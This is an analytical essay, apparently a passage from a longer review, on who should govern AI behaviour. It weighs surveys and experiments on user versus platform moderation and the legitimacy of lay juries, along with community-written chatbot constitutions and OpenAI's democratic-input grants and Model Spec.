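Individual users can also control an AI system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user of an AI agent, a system that can take actions like browsing websites or running code. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant gives the agent feedback and guidance. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for an important action, and an observer can only watch or switch it off. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose among these roles however capable the agent is, since even a very capable agent can ask for permission before each step. Two later works on agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), use the same levels. In Feng and colleagues' framework, the user is whoever makes the initial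 request, which may be another AI system. If someone has an agent email a hundred strangers, they may get to approve each message, but the strangers have no role. A community could make rules about what its members' agents may send, which would protect other people but also bind members who disagreed. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. That body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, and the proposal does not require it to give people affected by the agent a vote.

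## Points of dispute: burden, legitimacy, scale and company power

It is unclear whether people want the work of governing AI, whether others would accept their decisions, which groups should decide, and whether a company would comply. Two social media studies that Zhang co-wrote complicate her case.

### Do people want the work?

In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, Jhaver and Zhang (2023) surveyed 984 American adults, starting in November 2022, about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. For each type, respondents said whether they supported platforms removing it for everyone, and whether they supported a setting that lets each user choose how much of it to filter out. They then had to choose one of the two.

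| Type of content | Support removal by the platform | Support personal settings | Choose personal settings over removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 72.8% | 69.9% | 52.4% |
| Violent content | 73.1% | 72.6% | 52.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 66.2% | 72.1% | 55.3% |

Jhaver and Zhang conclude that more people want to control moderation themselves than leave it to platforms, but the majorities are small. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the results for hate speech and violence are hard to distinguish from an even split. Respondents who wanted no moderation also had to choose personal settings, because those could be set to zero. Some of the majority may therefore have wanted less moderation rather than the work of managing it themselves.

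People with above-average support for free speech had two to almost three times the odds of choosing personal settings. Those who thought the content strongly influenced other people were more likely to want the platform to remove it. The same could be true of AI, since someone who worries that a chatbot will give strangers dangerous advice gains little from adjusting their own.

The survey did not offer rules made by a community, the option Zhang has done most to promote. A later global survey also left out this option. Most people in that survey wanted platforms to restrict harmful content such as physical threats, according to the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*. When asked who should be responsible for making social media safer, 35% said platforms, 31% individual users and 30% governments, according to *People Are In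 Favor Of Social Media Moderation*, a blog post on what appears to be the same survey.

Even personal moderation settings take effort. Jhaver and Zhang point out that platforms offering them leave users with the hard decisions, the blame for mistakes and the mental work of configuring the settings. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), a study of users' views on such tools, recommends adding search and analytics to make them easier to set up. Making rules as a community would add meetings, votes and arguments with other members.

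Ovadya and colleagues reply to this "busy lives" objection that democratic governance does not need everyone to be interested all the time. If a company chooses a hundred people by lot, nobody else has to take part. Taking part may also change people's minds. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a report on ten projects that the company funded, says two teams found that people who had deliberated about an AI policy were more likely to think the public could help guide AI, though these people had already agreed to spend time on it.

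Choosing people by lot works less well inside a small community, where the same few members may get every request. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) report in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* that some Reddit communities have banned surveys because researchers sent them so many. They say that participation is work and that researchers should pay for it when appropriate. Payment would make the arrangement fairer, but it would not show that people want to govern. To find that out, researchers would have to offer company rules, personal settings and community rules side by side, say how many hours each takes, and check who is still taking part months later.

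### Do people accept lay decisions more than expert ones?

An experiment by Zhang and five co-authors did not support their expectation that users would accept decisions by digital juries, in which ordinary users decide together, more readily than decisions by experts. For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022), they recruited 93 American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw four real posts involving possible hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence, mostly chosen because people in an earlier survey had disagreed about them.

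Each post came with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers picked the decisions at random but told participants that one came from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from a panel of experts and one from a jury of users. Participants rated each process on five statements, such as whether it could be trusted or fair and whether Facebook should keep using it. The ratings added up to a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

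Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, but their lead over contractors was not significant. Juries did not differ significantly from contractors or algorithms. At the end, participants compared all four directly, and some named more than one, so the columns can total more than 100%.

| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
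|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Digital jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Juries did better than contractors here, but twice as many people called juries the least impartial process as called them the most impartial. About 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet jurors properly. Still, participants liked group decisions, and 42% suggested that groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than a single moderator.

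Whether participants agreed with the decision affected its legitimacy score much more than who had made it. Going from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points. There was no sign in the experiment that juries made an unwelcome decision easier to accept than the other processes did.

The study was small, and participants read only a short description of each process. They never watched a jury deliberate or saw its reasons, and they had no chance to get used to juries. Pan and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by putting an expert on each jury to guide the discussion. They also warn that the results may not apply to making rules, because every process in the experiment enforced rules that already existed.

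That limits what the experiment can show about AI. It is most relevant to members of the public judging individual chatbot replies, as in a case repository, and less relevant to people writing a constitution. Chatbots also differ in that users normally see only the answer and don't know who shaped the rules behind it. The outcome probably still matters to them, so someone angry about a chatbot's refusal is unlikely to feel much better on learning that a jury approved it.

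Supporters of lay decisions reasonably reply that many questions about AI are not technical. Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, gave an example at the company's online forum in April 2024. Mental health experts may know how to encourage a person to see a therapist, he said, but it is not clear that they should decide whether a chatbot ought to do that or keep talking. Ovadya and colleagues leave technical decisions to experts but think the public can handle choices about values. They point to citizens' assemblies that have dealt with complex subjects after hearing from experts.

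Lay people may also know things that experts do not. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, later helped a group for people returning from long prison terms write its own constitution. Under its rules, the chatbot should recommend a lawyer before a parole officer and understand that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients say. *Community Models*, CIP's undated report on the project, argues that an outside panel of experts would probably have missed such needs.

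Because people care so much about outcomes, a process may gain more acceptance by finding rules that most people like than by changing who decides. One of OpenAI's grant teams, Collective Dialogues, looked for rules with support across political groups. Its American participants produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced results they strongly opposed.

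A fairer test for AI would show everyone the same chatbot rules but tell some people that a company wrote them, others that experts did, and others that a public assembly did. The test should include rules that participants dislike, as well as people who had no part in the process.

### Is a community the right group to decide?

Zhang built her tools for groups whose members share a space and some norms. Hundreds of millions of people using the same chatbot do not form such a group. Zent and colleagues, who do not include Zhang, define an online community by its shared identity and norms, and conclude that ChatGPT users are not one. OpenAI's developer forum would meet that definition.

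CIP tried giving communities their own chatbots. Besides the group for former prisoners, its report describes groups for Nigerian digital influencers and for Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy. The members wrote their constitutions using a method much like the one Anthropic had used with the public. When someone asked a question, the model compared it with the constitution, drafted an answer, checked the draft against the principles and revised it.

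All three groups finished their constitutions, but members made little use of the chatbots. CIP explains that most people use AI alone and can usually get what they want from an ordinary chatbot by rewording their request. Members easily agreed that the AI should "be fair" but found it much harder to say what that meant or where existing models failed.

CIP concludes that communities should focus on systems that no individual user can control, such as a school district's AI tutors, a hospital's system for deciding which patients to treat first, or a state court's legal software. A student cannot escape the district's rules by writing a better prompt. The argument is convincing, but all three groups in the experiment made personal assistants, so it is better evidence of where community governance struggles than of where it works. CIP also gives no usage figures.

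Its experience fits the libertarian objection, which Ovadya and colleagues consider, that people should choose for themselves how they use AI. They mostly agree, except where a choice has wider effects or where people's everyday choices differ a lot from what they would want on reflection. They add that choice is often limited in practice, because switching AI systems can be hard when one is built into a device or service.

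Zent and colleagues make a more ambitious case for communities. They argue that a community of a few hundred to a few hundred thousand members is diverse enough to have real disagreements but small enough to settle them. Averaging everyone's preferences can produce a model that suits no one, while fitting a model to each person can create echo chambers. They propose that researchers build and test AI with communities as partners, using the communities' existing rules, guides and debates.

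One of their hypothetical examples is a mental health forum where members disagree about which posts are harmful. An automatic filter that bans certain topics removes too much, and a looser one lets dangerous posts through. After discussion, members decide to put a warning on posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harmful behavior now. The researchers then add a model that distinguishes past from present. The example illustrates well why a community might write a better rule than a general survey would produce, but real members might not reach such a neat compromise.

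Zent and colleagues also concede that discussions can amplify organizers and active members while leaving out people who mostly read. They do not know how to combine many communities' decisions into one general model. Communities may want different things and may express them in forms that are hard to combine, such as a constitution in one and a set of examples in another.

At the OpenAI forum, Ovadya suggested setting global guardrails and allowing more local values within them. This resembles the way Zhang and her colleagues divide power between platforms and communities. A school could then decide how its AI tutor corrects mistakes, but a much wider public would need to decide how safe a model must be before its developer releases it. To test the local part, researchers could compare community rules with the vendor's defaults in a school or hospital, and ask students or patients who never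 came to a meeting what they thought of both.

### Can the public bind a company?

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) says that "no single individual, company, or even country" should dictate decisions about how AI behaves. It announced a program of ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways of setting AI rules. Applicants could choose from questions such as when a chatbot should give legal advice or emotional support. OpenAI said that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

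Almost 1,000 teams applied. The ten winners included the University of Washington team behind the case repositories. Others built tools for video discussions, public audits of AI models and new kinds of voting. In January 2024, OpenAI reported several difficulties. People recruited online were sometimes more optimistic about AI than others, and speech recognition worked poorly in some Filipino languages. Many teams also found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day.

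OpenAI then promised to form a Collective Alignment team that would build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models, and would pilot the grant winners' prototypes. That April, Lee told the forum that this work had begun. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, and said it wanted much broader input.

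The larger result so far is the August 2025 survey on the Model Spec. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI has therefore kept part of its promise, though it decided which changes to accept.

OpenAI's reasons for having a Model Spec help explain why a developer might want to keep control of it. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, describes the document as a shared framework for training, evaluating and governing its models. The company revises individual parts as it learns from real use, and publishes the rules so that outsiders can criticize and help improve them. A developer could reasonably say that rules used for all these purposes have to fit together, and that the people who train and test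 the model are best placed to notice when one fails. If public opinion changes from day to day, a binding vote could tie the company to a view that people no longer hold.

These are good reasons for a company to draft the rules and update them quickly, but weaker reasons for it to have the final say on a question of values, such as whether a chatbot should offer emotional support. The public could decide that question for a limited time while the company worked out the wording. Collective Dialogues participants seem to have wanted something similar, since an average of 85% supported a clause saying that the policy should be updated regularly.

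Lee also gave the forum several reasons why OpenAI might share governance. He said nobody should trust a small group to always choose well for humanity. He also thought public input could increase trust and sales in local markets, make models more useful in different cultures, and help OpenAI avoid harsher regulation. Only his first reason clearly requires OpenAI to give up power.

Ovadya and colleagues consider three objections to democratic control of companies:

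- **Governments should regulate instead.** They reply that government action is crucial but slow, that AI crosses borders, and that some governments are themselves undemocratic. Companies also know more about their systems and could try out new democratic methods sooner.
- **Companies should serve their shareholders.** They reply that profit serves society only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually requires effective government.
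- **Democracy would slow AI development.** They accept that democratic processes can be slow, but think that investment could make them faster and that better decisions might even speed up innovation.

The reply about governments is least satisfying on how to bind a company, because a law still applies after a company changes its mind, while a voluntary commitment may not. OpenAI itself described its grant program as a complement to regulation, not a substitute. A little evidence supports Ovadya and colleagues on speed. The program gave teams about three months to build a process, try it with at least 500 people and report the results. But a quick experiment that binds nobody avoids the legal checks and negotiations that a binding decision would probably need.

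OpenAI's survey could not show whether the public can bind a company, because most participants' views already matched the Model Spec. In a real test, the developer would need to say in advance which decision it was handing over and who could enforce the result, and the public would then have to choose something the company did not want.
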